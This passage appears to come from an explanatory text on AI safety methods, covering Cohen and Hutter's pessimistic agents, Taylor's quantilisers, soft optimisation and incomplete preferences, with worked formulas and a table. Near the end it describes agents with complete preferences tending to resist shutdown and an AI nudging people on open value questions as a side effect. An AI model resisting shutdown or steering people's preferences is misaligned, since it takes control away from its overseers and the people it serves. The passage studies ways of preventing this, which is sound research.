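The guarantee is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if the designers can't describe that event. To prove this, Cohen and Hutter imagine a twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event occurs and then gives no reward ever again. While the event hasn't happened, no observation can distinguish the two. If the twin is among the models that the agent considers, any action that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or asks the mentor. If the agent initially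 gives the twin a probability of w, the chance that it never breaks the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

If w is one in a million and the designers want a 99% guarantee, the agent can ignore no more than a hundred-millionth of its belief. Letting the mentor act for a while first helps, because the agent learns enough to give both the true world and the twin a higher probability.

The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that the models are rich enough to include the twin, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above zero. The guarantee can rule out a catastrophe altogether only if the mentor also avoids causing one. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, and their performance results hold only in the long run. The guarantee also covers good events, so the agent might leave the first cure of a disease to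 the mentor.

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less, because all of its leading models come to match the true world. This result doesn't extend to admissible utility functions, because observation can't settle a question that the person's preferences leave open. An AI that applied the same pessimism to these functions would keep asking its mentor questions that the mentor couldn't answer.

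### Choosing among ordinary actions

Another approach is to limit how hard the AI searches. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser for this purpose. In the example from MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), an AI's goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A maximiser would take the most profitable action it could find. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

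Write P(a) for the ordinary probability of an action and c(a) for its hidden cost, which can't be negative. The actions that the quantiliser keeps had a total probability of q. Their probabilities must now add up to 1, so each one rises from P(a) to P(a)/q, while every other action drops to zero. The quantiliser's probability Q(a) is therefore never more than P(a)/q, and

expected cost = ΣQ(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·ΣP(a)·c(a).

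The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. If ordinary trades cause a crash once in a million trades, a quantiliser with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000. The designers don't need to know what the harm is. Any rule with this guarantee must keep every Q(a) at or below P(a)/q. The quantiliser gives the best actions as much probability as that limit allows, so no other such rule achieves a higher expected utility.

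This is an advantage over the minimum, because it limits rare disasters as measured by any admissible function, including those nobody thought to list. The table applies it to the earlier model, in which 1% of ordinary outcomes are unfamiliar. The quantiliser ranks outcomes by u1, and u2 is another admissible function.

| Fraction q | Average score by u1 | Average score by u2 | Chance of an unfamiliar outcome | Most that any expected cost can grow |
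|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3% | 10 times |
| 1% | 3.1 | 2.2 | 22% | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 5.6 | 0.6 | 98% | 1,000 times |

Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% improves both scores. Narrowing the selection further continues to raise u1 but lowers u2 to 0.6, since nearly every remaining outcome is unfamiliar. Designers who saw only u1 wouldn't know when to stop narrowing the selection.

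*Explained simply: quantilizers* describes the method as giving up some capability for safety. The quantiliser can't take an action that has zero probability in ordinary behaviour, even if that action is brilliant and harmless. The guarantee is also of little use against harms that ordinary behaviour causes all the time, such as those to farm animals, because a limit of a hundred times the present harm would not protect them.

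The choice of which distribution of actions counts as ordinary is also arbitrary. Suppose the distribution contains 1,000 equally likely actions, one of which is dangerous but scores highest. With q = 1%, the quantiliser keeps the top ten actions and picks the dangerous one 10% of the time. If the list contained ten near-copies of that action, the quantiliser would almost always pick one of them. A record of human behaviour would be a more natural starting point, but it contains no examples of things people have never done, such as rearranging a galaxy.

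Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If the AI picks from the top 10% at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10²⁰ times as likely as it would be without that selection. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this, but the designers need a distribution of ordinary plans to do it.

A team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, studied similar methods, which it called soft optimisation. One version sets a target score and samples from the ordinary sequences of actions that reach it. Because this sampling is a statistical inference problem, existing techniques that treat reinforcement learning as inference can approximate it. The method is a quantiliser whose q is the share of ordinary sequences that reach the target, so an ambitious target makes q tiny even if nobody chose a tiny q. If only one ordinary sequence in a billion reaches the target, the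 expected harm can be up to a billion times the ordinary level.

Aouad and colleagues' 2026 rule for reward models ties the KL divergence to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A quantiliser's KL divergence from ordinary behaviour is log(1/q), so by their rule q could shrink roughly in inverse proportion to that number. But a quantiliser is stricter than a limit on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues showed that a model can satisfy such a limit and still, very rarely, do something extreme. A quantiliser can't make that extreme action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour.

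### Leaving ties open

All these rules still settle every comparison somehow. The AI could instead leave some of them open and preserve the options until the person has a preference. Suppose there are two futures, and each is worth 1 by one admissible function and 0 by the other. If the AI tosses a coin now, the person has an even chance of getting the future they would eventually favour. If it waits, it loses a fraction d of the value, but there is a chance p that the person forms a preference in the meantime. Waiting is then worth (1 − d)·(0.5 + 0.5p), which is more than 0.5 when

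p > d/(1 − d).

Waiting that loses 10% of the value is therefore worthwhile if the person has more than an 11% chance of making up their mind. If they never will, waiting isn't worth any loss. In some cases waiting also decides the question, as at Notre-Dame, where the relic burns while an AI keeps its options open.

Asking the person takes less time, and their answer can be a real commitment even if it doesn't reveal a preference they already had. But a synthesis may involve millions of open comparisons, far more than anyone could consider. The AI must then choose which ones to ask about and how to word the questions, and either choice can influence the answers. It could ask only about the comparisons on which the admissible functions disagree most, but the size of a disagreement again depends on how the designers scaled those functions.

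Finally, the AI can act on incomplete preferences. It rejects an option if another is better by every admissible function, and otherwise has no preference. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) uses such preferences to build agents that don't resist shutdown. An agent with complete preferences will usually want either to keep running or to shut down, because any small bonus breaks an exact tie, as the extra $1,000 did in the choice between law and philosophy. The proposed agents have preferences only between courses of action of equal length. Given some further plausible conditions, they never give anything up to make a longer or shorter run more likely, but they still pursue their goals within a run of any length.

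An AI with similar gaps in its preferences about human values wouldn't spend resources pushing people towards one side of an open question. But it might push them there as a side effect of pursuing something else, and it would have no reason to avoid this side effect. It would also need some way to choose among options it can't compare.

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave the agent worse off. Suppose an AI is arranging a career for the person who can't choose between law and philosophy, and it has found a law job with the extra $1,000. It has no preference between that job and philosophy, so it may switch to philosophy. It also has no preference between philosophy and law without the extra money, so it may switch back to law. The person then has the same legal career but $1,000 less.

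Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that the agent can refuse any option worse than one it has already given up. After switching to philosophy, the AI would turn down the second swap and lose nothing. But it would then be acting as if philosophy were better than the lower-paid law job, only because of the order in which the offers came. After enough trades, its past choices would have settled many of the comparisons that the person left open. This resembles the pie problem that made Armstrong want a utility function. Critics see this as a reason to complete the preferences at the start, but then the designers have to decide which career is better.
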